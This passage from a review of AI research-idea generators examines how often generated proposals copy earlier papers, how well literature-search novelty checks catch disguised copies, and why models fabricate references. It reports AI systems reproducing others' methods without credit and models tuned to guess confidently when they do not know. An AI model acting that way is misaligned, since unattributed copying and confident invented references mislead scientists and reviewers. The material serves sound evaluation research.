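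Time also matters. Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes per review and had to justify five scores, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent over an hour on a document, looking only for earlier work that matched it. The first group did check for existing work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to papers to explain why a proposal was not novel, but they stopped sooner.

Some evidence also suggests that novelty scores fall when people examine ideas more closely, even without being told to suspect a problem. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) randomly assigned model-generated and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. When blind reviewers scored the finished projects, the model's ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and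 overall score, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Gupta and Pruthi compare their instructions to asking programmers to find bugs. Somebody who assumes there are bugs will find more of them, and anyone can check afterwards whether they are real. The comparison only partly fits, because a bug usually either crashes the program or doesn't, while "a significant part of the method" is a matter of degree, and an expert who expects copying will tend to give the higher score. The check with the source authors suggests that some experts did, since it lowered the expert's score by one point in 33.3 per cent of cases and by two or more in 22.2 per cent. One might have expected people to over-recognise their own work, so these lower scores make the 24 per cent figure more credible. The 36 per cent figure is less credible, because some of the six unconfirmed cases would presumably have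 dropped out under the same check.

### Is 24 per cent a lot?

With 50 documents, the 95 per cent interval around 24 per cent runs from about 14 to 37 per cent. The sample wasn't random, because experts chose which proposals to rate and may have picked ones that seemed familiar. Gupta had read ten of the published examples during exploratory work and found heavy overlap in six, and the total includes those scores after adjustment. Findings that prompt a study tend to be overestimates. If all five copied examples are among the 12 confirmed cases, the rate among the 36 newly generated proposals is 7 in 36, or 19 per cent.

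Gupta and Pruthi call 24 per cent a lower bound, since one expert per proposal will miss sources that a second would have known. This is a fair point, and the resulting undercount could easily outweigh the other biases.

The bigger gap is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. When a peer reviewer asked for a control group, Gupta and Pruthi confirmed that there was none and offered a substitute. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find complaints of plagiarism in old peer reviews of 990 conference papers from 2016 and 2017. The rate of complaints ranged from 0.8 per cent at one conference to 6.3 per cent at another.

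This comparison undercuts their own argument, because the reviewers of those papers were doing ordinary reviewing, and according to Gupta and Pruthi, experts overlook copying in that situation. Ordinary reviewers also missed the source of "Semantic Resonance". A low rate under those conditions is therefore weak evidence of what a determined search would find in human work.

Another rough comparison suggests the opposite. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023, keeping those whose novelty the reviewers roughly agreed on. On a five-point scale, 75 were "not novel", meaning that every aspect already existed, and 299 were "marginally novel", meaning that they were minor variations of existing work. Together these make up 27 per cent, even though the reviewers had not been told to suspect copying.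 But human authors normally cite the work they vary, so the figure is a better measure of redundancy than of copying.

The AI Scientist's developers made a similar argument in reply to Gupta and Pruthi, saying that many of the missing references were omissions of a kind that human authors also make. In January 2025, two researchers in India e-mailed Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher, to say that an AI-generated manuscript had used his methods without credit, according to Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, a digest of a feature in *Nature*. Park thought the methods closely resembled his, but not closely enough to call it plagiarism.

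Gupta and Pruthi's fallback argument is that the human rate hardly matters, because models make unoriginal papers so easy to produce that they could overwhelm peer review. That is a good point about journals, but for a scientist deciding whether to use an idea generator, whether an idea is redundant matters more than whether it counts as plagiarism. A fifth to a quarter of this system's proposals were probably redundant.

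The two studies can both be right, because Si and colleagues compared the model's proposals with median human ones, while Gupta and Pruthi counted how many generated proposals had an identifiable source. Many proposals could be copies even with an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10. No experiment has yet given experts a mixture of human and generated proposals, all in the same style, and required them to presume that every one is copied.

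### Newer models

*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026) is the closest to a replication with recent systems. Six experts rated proposals from five kinds of system on a scale of 0 to 5. Novelty averaged 4.17 for both Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Google's Co-Scientist, in which several agents debate an idea, 3.83 for a deep research agent on GPT-5.1, and 2.17 for a system that only criticised and revised its own drafts. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that the more elaborate systems plagiarise less.

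This evidence isn't very strong. Each average rests on six ratings, and the paper gives the number of proposals as five in one place and thirty in another. More importantly, the experts rated how original a proposal seemed, a test that "Semantic Resonance" had already passed. Saraogi and colleagues say they did not repeat the search for sources.

*AgentRxiv* (2025), a project in which AI agents build on each other's papers, ran the abstracts of its best papers through three plagiarism detectors, which found no plagiarism. Gupta and Pruthi showed in separate tests that such detectors are poor at catching reworded ideas. When the project's researchers read the papers, they saw some novelty but mostly variations on existing algorithms. This seems to match a 3 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale, or perhaps a 2.

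*IdeaTaste*, the largest recent comparison, has the human control that the others lack, but it compares proposals with later papers, not earlier ones. Six models wrote over 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025. A program then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026, and compared those papers with one another. The proposals matched ideas in the 2026 papers at only 18 per cent of the rate at which the papers matched each other. They often shared a problem or motivation with a human paper, but much less often a concrete approach or research plan.

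The project used blind expert reviews to test whether proposals without a human counterpart were promising ideas that everybody had overlooked. These proposals got the worst ratings of all, and the generated proposals in general trailed the human papers most on expected success. A low rate of overlap with published work is therefore not enough to recommend a system, because a model can most easily avoid overlap by proposing ideas that probably won't work.

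## Can a literature search tell whether an idea is new?

AI-Researcher and The AI Scientist both search for earlier versions of an idea before accepting it. Every document that Gupta and Pruthi's experts scored 5, meaning it matched earlier work step by step, had passed such a check.

A novelty check can miss an earlier paper with the same idea because the search may not find the paper, or because the model may read it and not see that the idea is the same. A developer can hide either fault by making the check stricter, but a stricter check also rejects more ideas that are new. The share of redundant ideas that a check catches therefore means little unless we also know how many new ideas it rejects.

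### The standard check

AI-Researcher's check is typical. It runs at the end, on finished proposals:

1. A language model reads the proposal and writes a query for the Semantic Scholar database.
2. The model looks at the results and writes another query. It stops after collecting 100 papers or after ten rounds, whichever comes first.
3. The model scores each paper for relevance, and the program keeps the top ten.
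4. The model compares the proposal with each of the ten in turn and decides whether the two are substantially the same.
5. A single yes is enough for the program to discard the proposal. Otherwise the proposal passes.

This filter discarded only about 1 per cent of proposals, but when experts later read some of the new ones, they traced roughly a fifth of those to earlier work.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 17 systems for *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) and found variations on this procedure. The Chain of Ideas system makes up to three queries, reads five results from each, and returns a rejected idea with the paper it resembles. Google's AI co-scientist reviews each hypothesis twice. In the first review, a model uses only its memory to discard hypotheses it considers already known. The second review uses web search or a library the scientist supplies, and summarises what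 is known for comparison.

Systems also differ in how they treat an idea when the search is inconclusive. In Chain of Ideas, an idea passes if the search returns no papers. The AI Scientist rejects an idea by default if its model has reached no decision after ten rounds. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) ran The AI Scientist's prompt on 32 test ideas and got the default answer for 18 of them.

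### Finding the paper and recognising it

To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi made copies whose sources they knew. They took 480 papers from AI-Researcher's own literature searches, 40 on each of 12 topics, and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a research proposal that disguised the copying. They used GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. They then asked both models to detect the copying under three conditions. The table shows the percentage of copies each model recognised.

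| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model receives the proposal and its source | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| Model relies on memory | 1.3 | 32.7 |
| Model searches Semantic Scholar | 51.3 | 68.5 |

Dividing the third row by the first gives a rough estimate of how often the search found the source. If a model recognises 88.8 per cent of the copies when it has the source, and the whole check catches 51.3 per cent, then the search must have delivered the source about

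$$\frac{51.3}{88.8}\approx 0.58$$

of the time. For GPT-4o the figure is 68.5/89.0, or about 0.77.

Out of 100 copies, Claude's check missed about 49. It would have missed 11 of these even if given the source, and it missed the other 38 or so because the search didn't find the source. GPT-4o missed about 32, around 20 of them because of the search. So the search caused roughly three quarters of Claude's misses and two thirds of GPT-4o's. "Search" here includes the choice of queries, the database's ranking and the cut to ten papers, and the test can't separate their effects. These figures also assume that copies whose sources are hard to find are no harder to recognise. If they are harder to recognise, the search did slightly worse than the figures suggest, though Claude's search must have found the source for at least 51 per cent of copies.

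GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the disguises. Claude's 1.3 per cent is therefore the more worrying figure for a review done from memory, such as the co-scientist's first review, although the co-scientist uses different, newer models.

Gupta and Pruthi also gave 36 of the copies to OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers, and to Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism detector. Neither system caught any of them. For the documents that the experts and source authors had confirmed as copies, OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers each time but named the true source only once. Turnitin never identified the source, which is unsurprising because it matches text.

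Gupta and Pruthi used two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and stopped the search at 50 papers and five rounds, half the usual limits. A current system might well find more. In other respects the test was easy, because each proposal copied a single paper, and all the copied papers came from Semantic Scholar, so its database contained them.

But all 480 proposals were copies. A program that answered "copied" every time would have scored 100 per cent.

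### ClaimNov

Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of error and built their own check, ClaimNov. They reason that most good papers reuse something, so it makes little sense to accept or reject a proposal as a whole. ClaimNov searches for each of the proposal's claimed contributions separately.

ClaimNov first uses a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract one to four claims from the proposal and label each as a problem, method, resource (such as a dataset) or result. It has already done the same for the abstracts of the earlier papers. For each claim in the proposal, it uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier claims with the same label, taking at most one from each paper. It retrieves at least ten if the papers supply that many, and up to 40 from a large collection.

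GPT-4o-mini then grades how far each earlier claim covers the new one:

| Level | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Same topic only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Partly covers it, but important details differ | 0.5 |
| 4 | Mostly covers it, with minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | Fully covers it | 1 |

ClaimNov sorts the values from highest to lowest, calls them $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k$, and computes a weighted average in which each value counts half as much as the one before:

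$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}\,e_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}0.5^{\,i-1}},\qquad \text{novelty}=1-\text{coverage}$$

Take the idea from the Graph2Idea example, a microphone at each end of a car's battery pack. Suppose the collection is so small that it holds only three method claims. One invented paper has already done exactly this in a battery pack (level 5). The paper on water pipes compares arrival times for a different purpose (level 3), and *Listening for Failure* puts contact microphones on batteries but compares nothing (level 2). The values are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so

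$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1+0.5\times0.5+0.25\times0.25}{1+0.5+0.25}=\frac{1.3125}{1.75}=0.75$$

and the novelty is 0.25. A plain average would give a coverage of only 0.58, because the two weaker matches would count as much as the exact one.

Even with the discount, the score cannot settle whether a claim is new. If ClaimNov retrieves ten claims, of which one is an exact match and nine are unrelated, the coverage is 1/1.998, or 0.50, so a claim copied exactly from an isolated paper would still count as half new.

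ClaimNov also combines the novelty scores of a proposal's claims into a weighted average, giving each problem claim a weight of 0.4, each result 0.3, each method 0.2 and each resource 0.1. Liu and colleagues give the example of a disguised copy of a reinforcement learning paper. Its two method claims each scored 0.39 for novelty and its result claim 0.38, but its problem claim, about which tasks to test on, scored 0.75. The weighted average is 0.52, which makes the copy look moderately novel.

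A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, therefore makes the final decision. It receives the list of claims, the best matches for each claim with their levels, and the abstracts of the papers the matches came from. It then decides whether any one of those papers addresses the same core problem with the same core approach. In this case, it rejected the proposal and named the source. When Liu and colleagues removed the source from the collection, the proposal passed.

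Even when claims are judged separately, one old claim should not be enough to reject a proposal. One variant of ClaimNov rejected a proposal if an earlier paper had established its central claim. It caught every copy but also rejected 56.8 per cent of the new ideas.

### Seven checks on the same proposals

Liu and colleagues audited ClaimNov and seven existing checks on the same material. To measure how often each check caught a copied idea, they took 95 papers from a 2026 machine learning conference. All of the papers first appeared after the judge's training data ended, so the judge could not remember them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each paper as a proposal in four ways, from a simple change of voice to a version meant to look like unrelated work, which produced 380 disguised copies. Each check could search a pool of up to 20 papers, made up of the source paper and its closest predecessors.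 The researchers then repeated the test with the source removed, in which case the check should pass the proposal.

To measure false alarms, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 ideas from the abstracts of 30 papers published in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for ideas with at least one contribution established by papers published after March 2026 and no contribution established by earlier papers in the pool. The 400 test ideas come from this group, so researchers later published at least part of each one.

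| Check | Copies caught | Rejected with source removed | False alarms on later-published ideas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Researcher (Si and colleagues) | 100% | 94% | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 100% | 24% | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 95% | 31% | 39.2% |
| Chain of Ideas | 97% | 8% | 3.8% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 68% | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% |
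| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

AI-Researcher's filter caught every copy, but that means little because it rejected almost everything. AutoResearchClaw measures only word overlap, so it caught most copies that changed only the voice and none that used different vocabulary. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist have no pass mark of their own, so Liu and colleagues had to supply one. ScholarEval does less badly with the best possible pass mark, which catches 94 per cent of copies but has a 29.5 per cent false-alarm rate.

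ClaimNov and Chain of Ideas did far better than the rest, and the difference between them is not statistically reliable. Chain of Ideas rejects an idea only if it is nearly identical to an earlier paper. ClaimNov's final call to the judge costs 1 cent per proposal, a quarter of what the call costs in Chain of Ideas.

### One filter, two reputations

Gupta and Pruthi found that checks like AI-Researcher's miss a third to a half of deliberate copies, and that AI-Researcher's own filter discards about 1 per cent of proposals. In the audit, the same filter caught every copy but also rejected nearly everything else.

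The results on catching copies differ mostly because of the size of the pool searched. The filter had at most 20 papers to search and got ten results for each query, so it could hardly miss the source. The test therefore barely measured whether a search can find the source, the step at which most of Gupta and Pruthi's copies were missed.

The pool probably explains some of the false alarms too. It contained only papers closely related to each idea, and the audit compared each proposal with up to five of them. The filter rejects a proposal after a single yes, so if the model wrongly answered yes for one in five of these papers, the filter would reject $1-0.8^5$, or 67 per cent, of new ideas after five comparisons. When the filter searches all of Semantic Scholar by keyword, more of the papers it reads are likely to be distantly related and so less likely to get a wrong yes. The audit also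 used a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may be stricter than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nobody has compared the two versions directly.

ClaimNov's good results need the same caution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed pools limit what they can say about search, and they enlarged the pools for 40 of the papers from 20 to about 200. With the larger pools, ClaimNov caught 28 of 40 when the disguises were most thorough, down from 35. Chain of Ideas caught 35 with the larger pools, but it also rejected eight proposals when the source was missing, while ClaimNov rejected one. A pool of 200 is still much easier to search than a database the size of OpenAlex.

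### Ideas that repeat a paper without copying it

A generated idea can be redundant without being a reworded version of one paper. Liu and colleagues also tested this, in an appendix. Among the 3,000 generated ideas, Opus 4.6 found many that matched an existing paper as a whole. ClaimNov rejected only 18 per cent of the 407 such ideas it checked. The same judge rejected 55 per cent when it read the eight nearest abstracts without ClaimNov's list of claims.

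These matches are uncertain because a model made them, so annotators compared 15 of the ideas with 20 abstracts each. They judged nine to be already published. A version of ClaimNov rejected one of those nine. The simpler judge rejected seven of them, along with three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new.

The annotators also read 45 of the supposedly new ideas from the false-alarm test and confirmed only 28 as new, or about 60 per cent when the sample is weighted to represent all 400. ClaimNov rejected two of the 28, which is a good false-alarm rate, but it rejected none of the 17 that the annotators considered already published. Its apparent precision therefore comes partly from rejecting few ideas, whether or not they are new.

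The disguised copies may have suited ClaimNov particularly well because each kept all the main contributions of its source, so several claims matched the same paper. A model that arrives at a published method independently may give it a different motivation and expect different results, so its claims would match only in part. For a scientist who wants to avoid repeating published work, these accidental repeats may well be more common than deliberate copies.

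ClaimNov's leniency does help with work that is partly new. Liu and colleagues collected 160 conference submissions for which a reviewer had said that an earlier paper contained one of the contributions. The conference still accepted 62 of them. AI-Researcher's filter rejected 81 per cent of these 62, the first AI Scientist 53 per cent, Chain of Ideas 10 per cent and ClaimNov 3 per cent.

In a related test, they inserted a contribution from an existing paper into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov passed 91 and Chain of Ideas passed 76. But ClaimNov ranked the right earlier paper first for only 25, while an ordinary keyword search did so for 74. Anyone using ClaimNov to find which paper to cite would do well to run the keyword search too.

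### Judging novelty with the papers in hand

Models recognised most copies when given the source paper. Grading an idea's novelty is much harder, even when the model doesn't have to do the search. Schopf and Färber built RINoBench, their collection of conference ideas, to test this. A model receives an idea, a five-point scale from "not novel" to "highly novel", and about 25 titles and abstracts from the reference list of the paper the idea came from. It must give the grade that the reviewers' scores imply and explain why.

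The researchers tested seven models on 277 of the ideas. Their main measure was macro-F1, the average over the five grades of how well a model finds the ideas that deserve a grade without giving that grade to others. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2 out of 100, but picking grades at random would score about 18.5 on average, given how many test ideas have each grade. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.93 points on average, while always answering 3 would be off by 0.86.

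The models mostly answered 3 or 4. None of the seven correctly identified any of the 15 ideas graded "not novel", which are the ideas a novelty check is meant to find.

Newer models have not done much better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) ran the test on six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best score was 17.1. Only Gemini 3 Pro ever gave the lowest grade correctly.

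The explanations were much better than the grades. The models mentioned most of the points that reviewers had made about what was already known and what was new, and seldom invented any. This suggested to Schopf and colleagues that a model contains more information about an idea's novelty than its grade reflects. They stopped open-weight models at the end of their reasoning, took the numbers from the last internal layer, and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from them. Gemma 3 27B reached 25.2 this way.

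That is better than guessing, but still poor. The classifier also learned from the reviewers' grades of 1,104 other ideas, so some of the gain may come from learning how reviewers use the scale. Even reviewers who roughly agreed did not always give the same score, which limits how accurately any model can predict their scores.

### What searching adds to the judge

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* tested whether retrieved papers improve a judge's decisions. It took papers submitted to a 2026 conference whose reviewers clearly agreed that the contribution was original, and paired them with either rejected papers that reviewers had called unoriginal or ideas that an older model wrote in a single attempt. Some judges saw only the ideas, while others also received the abstracts of five related papers published before the submission deadline.

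The abstracts helped some judges by up to 16 points but made little difference to most. The researchers read ten cases in which a judge was right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In one, the judge had accepted an idea that combined two concepts, but after receiving one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing ingredients. In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a mix of known components, but with the abstracts it called the idea novel "relative to the provided related work", treating five abstracts as if they were the whole literature.

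Better search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search and unlimited queries, scored 0.78 out of 1 on the test with generated ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, with only the five abstracts, scored 0.89 at a tenth of the cost. Because the models were different, the comparison is weak evidence of how much the search helped.

This test was about whether an idea meets the standard of a leading conference. A search can't settle that, because an unpublished idea may still be too obvious to interest anyone. Literature should help more with the narrower question of whether a particular paper already contains the idea, which ClaimNov tests with disguised copies.

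The judges' verdicts were also unstable. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs that included a generated idea when the prompt no longer included the information that conference reviewers had found only one of the two novel.

### Two checks that search more carefully

The Idea Novelty Checker, built by Shahid and colleagues, is designed mainly to find the ten papers most relevant to judging whether an idea is new. It searches by keyword and likely title, then uses the whole idea as a query to find similar passages. It keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's, and a model ranks them by whether they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. GPT-4o then judges the idea's novelty by comparing it with the top ten, guided by 15 expert-labelled examples.

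In a test on 58 ideas that were not new, the full system recognised 90 per cent. It recognised 14 per cent when an ordinary relevance ranking replaced the one based on purpose and mechanism, and 5 per cent with keyword search alone. The gap between the two rankings is weaker evidence for careful ranking than it looks, because their lists of ten papers had eight in common on average. The other two papers must have made nearly all the difference, which could happen if one of them was usually the source paper or if the judge was unstable. The test also contained no new ideas, so it could not measure how often the system mistakes a new idea for an old one.

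The novelty checker in *Human-LLM Compound System for Scientific Ideation through Facet Recombination and Novelty Evaluation* (2024) classifies an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in even one respect, so a known method evaluated in a new way would pass. When the checker rejects an idea, the system suggests three replacements, each with one such element changed. Changing one element is an easy way to pass the check, but it may not make the idea more interesting.

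Later, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* compared the Idea Novelty Checker and The AI Scientist's check with plain prompts that used no search. The cheapest of these prompts beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost up to 32 times less.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed *OpenNovelty* to help peer reviewers, so it starts from a finished manuscript. It extracts up to three contributions and writes 6 to 12 search queries. In their example, the searches returned 2,328 results, which the program narrowed to 73 papers. A model then compares each contribution with the full text of the closest papers and quotes the passages it relies on. A separate program checks that the quoted words occur in both documents.

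A reader can check a claim of overlap in a minute or two by looking up the quotations, but a finding that nothing overlaps comes with no passage to check. Zhang and colleagues have run OpenNovelty on more than 500 conference submissions and published the reports, but give no error rates.

For their audit, Liu and colleagues built a simplified imitation that used keyword search and abstracts. When it rejected a proposal only if every contribution was old, it caught 379 of the 380 copies and wrongly rejected 11.5 per cent of the later-published ideas. When one old contribution was enough for rejection, it wrongly rejected 55.8 per cent of those ideas.

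## Why do language models invent references?

A language model that writes references without searching relies only on its parametric memory, and some of its references match no existing paper. These invented references usually still look correct, with the authors, title, journal, year and identifier in the expected places.

### A string of rare facts

During training, a language model reads millions of references but may meet any particular one only a few times. It therefore learns the format far better than the facts. Suppose a scientist asks a model, without search, for a source for the claim that lithium cells make sounds before they fail. The model might compose the following invented reference:

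| Part | What the model writes | Why it looks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | *Acoustic Precursors of Failure in Lithium-Ion Pouch Cells* | The words often occur together in this field |
| Authors | Two surnames from papers on battery testing | Both belong to real researchers |
| Journal | A well-known battery journal | It publishes many papers like this |
| Year | 2019 | Research on the subject was growing then |
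| DOI | The journal's usual opening, "2019" and six digits | The journal's other DOIs have the same form |

A language model generates each part of an invented reference to fit the others, but no paper has all of them. The DOI is the clearest example. It starts with a pattern that appears thousands of times in the training data, but its last six digits are close to arbitrary. If the DOI leads to a paper at all, that paper will almost certainly not match the rest of the reference.

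*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which only the identifier was wrong. One model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and the cardiovascular system but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another gave a correct title on immunotherapy with the identifier of an economics paper. PubMed has assigned tens of millions of numbers, so a made-up one often belongs to a real paper.

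A reference is correct only if every part of it is, so small error rates in the parts combine into a larger one. Topaz and colleagues examined references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was correct in 97.1 per cent of them, the year in 95.8 per cent and the author list in 51.7 per cent. The product of these rates is 48.1 per cent, close to the 48.3 per cent of references that had no errors. The incorrect author lists typically began with the correct first author and continued with invented coauthors, probably because most texts that mention a paper name only its first author.

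### What theory predicts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training produces errors like these even if the training text contains none. Its main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. A model cannot work out a person's birthday from their name and profession, so it has to have read the date. Much the same is true of the last digits of a DOI.

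The argument compares writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can act as a judge if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose this judge is wrong about a share *m* of statements in an even mix of true and false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of false statements in the model's own writing is at least

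$$2m-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of plausible statements that are true and false, and δ measures how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training text. δ is usually small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text.

For people the model has never read about, the judge can do no better than chance at telling right birthdays from wrong ones, so *m* is about one half. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 − δ, so nearly every such birthday the model states will be wrong.

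How often a model is asked about facts missing from its training text depends on how many facts appear there only once. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations that occur exactly once in the sample. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday notices in the training text are the only ones about that person, then about one in five later questions will concern somebody who is not in the notices. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

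References are less arbitrary than birthdays, since a model can guess that a paper on battery chemistry appeared in a battery journal. The theory therefore explains errors in coauthors and identifiers better than errors in journals and years.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

A model could avoid all these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because developers tune them to score well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

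Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of getting a reference completely right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and declining earns 0. A model tuned on such tests should guess every time, however low its chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose including a confidence level *t* in each question and telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*. A wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and declining would lose none. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 40% chance of being right would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5 points on average. They want developers to add this rule to the main benchmarks, because a separate test for false statements would have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

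The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under both rules to see how much the change would help. People also ask for references in ways that reward guessing. In the audit described next, the instructions were "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers", so a model that was confident of only five could not follow both.

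### Ten models, four fields

Early studies found high rates of fabrication in models that are now obsolete. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in 2023 and found that 55 per cent of those from GPT-3.5 and 18 per cent of those from GPT-4 did not exist. A 2024 study of economics topics by Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval found that over 30 per cent of GPT-3.5's references did not exist.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environment, biomedicine, and language processing and AI. One prompt asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Both required the title, authors, journal and year of every paper. Naser ran each prompt three times and looked up the references in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic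 Scholar.

A program scored each reference against the closest record it found:

$$\text{score}=100\,(0.6\,T+0.2\,A+0.2\,Y)$$

*T* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, and *A* and *Y* measure agreement on authors and year. A reference with a score of 80 or more counted as real, and everything else counted as hallucinated. Naser also reports rates with the threshold lowered to 65.

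| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

At the stricter threshold of 80, GPT-5-mini had the lowest failure rate of the ten models and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest. Across all ten, 41.7 per cent of references failed at 80 and 17.4 per cent failed at 65.

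The lower threshold is probably closer to the truth. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, it found that 71 were real papers. The formula can also penalize a harmless omission more than a serious error. For a real paper with a ten-word title, a reference with the correct authors and year but only the four title words before the colon scores 24 + 20 + 20 = 64, which counts as hallucinated even at the lower threshold. A reference with the full title and correct year but invented authors scores 60 + 20 = 80 and passes.

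Every model did worse when asked for recent papers, with an average rate of 74.1 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for influential work. The rate also varied by field, from 26.6 per cent in language processing and AI to 50.1 per cent in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls and leaves fewer traces online. Both results fit the idea that models are best at recalling what appears most often in their training text. A 2025 study by Linardon and colleagues also fits this idea. In that study, GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar disorders.

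The rates for the two kinds of prompt are both well above the overall 41.7 per cent, so some references must have come from elsewhere. The overall figures probably include a third kind of prompt, which gave the model a list of papers and asked it to pick five. A model that gave eight papers from memory in each of 606 responses and picked five from a list in each of another 606 would give about 7,900 references in total, and eight of the ten models gave between 6,802 and 8,952. Nearly all the papers picked from a list would be real, so including them would make the models' memory look better than it is.

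This matters most for GPT-5-mini, which gave only 3,555 references. If it picked five papers from every list, 3,030 of its references came from the lists and about 525 from memory.

Naser also concludes that models fabricate references only when asked for them, because none of the 3,030 responses in a control condition contained a reference. But the control condition included an instruction not to cite anything, so the result shows only that the models complied.

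### A bias toward famous papers

The references that matched a real paper were mostly to highly cited papers. Depending on the model, the median matched paper had between about 360 and about 1,130 citations, while Naser puts the typical median in these fields at between 50 and 100. Between 77 and 92 per cent of the matched papers were free to read, compared with 50 to 55 per cent of the literature as a whole.

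Part of this comes from the prompts, since a model asked for influential papers should name highly cited ones. The comparison also leaves out references that failed to match, and a model is more likely to get obscure papers wrong. Still, a scientist who kept only the verified references would have a list of well-known, freely available work, and would probably know much of it already.

### When several models name the same paper

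A reference has one correct form and many wrong ones, so two models that have memorized a paper's details will tend to produce the same reference, while two that guess will usually produce different ones. In Naser's data, 16.5 per cent of the titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 87.4 per cent of those that two models produced and 95.6 per cent of those that three or more produced.

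Asking a single model the same question several times works in a similar way. Of the titles a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6 per cent were real, compared with 88.9 per cent of those it gave at least twice.

The lists probably inflate these figures, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will often choose the same ones. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54 per cent of their titles, while most pairs of models shared 15 to 25 per cent. Naser suggests that this overlap reflects shared training, but we would also expect it if most of their references came from the lists.

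Independent evidence indicates that invented references vary. Topaz and colleagues gave models 50 passages that had each been published with a fabricated reference, and the models hardly ever reproduced it. The titles the models generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the fabricated originals, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1 per cent of the identifiers matched.

Agreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a paper exists, but disagreement is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Roughly one in six titles named by only one model was real, and these are presumably the lesser-known papers that a scientist is least likely to find without help. A database lookup also finds those papers, and it costs less than asking three models.

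### Filling a gap in a biomedical text

Topaz and colleagues set a harder task. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it, with its title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. The models could not search. They came from eight developers and were released between March 2023 and May 2026.

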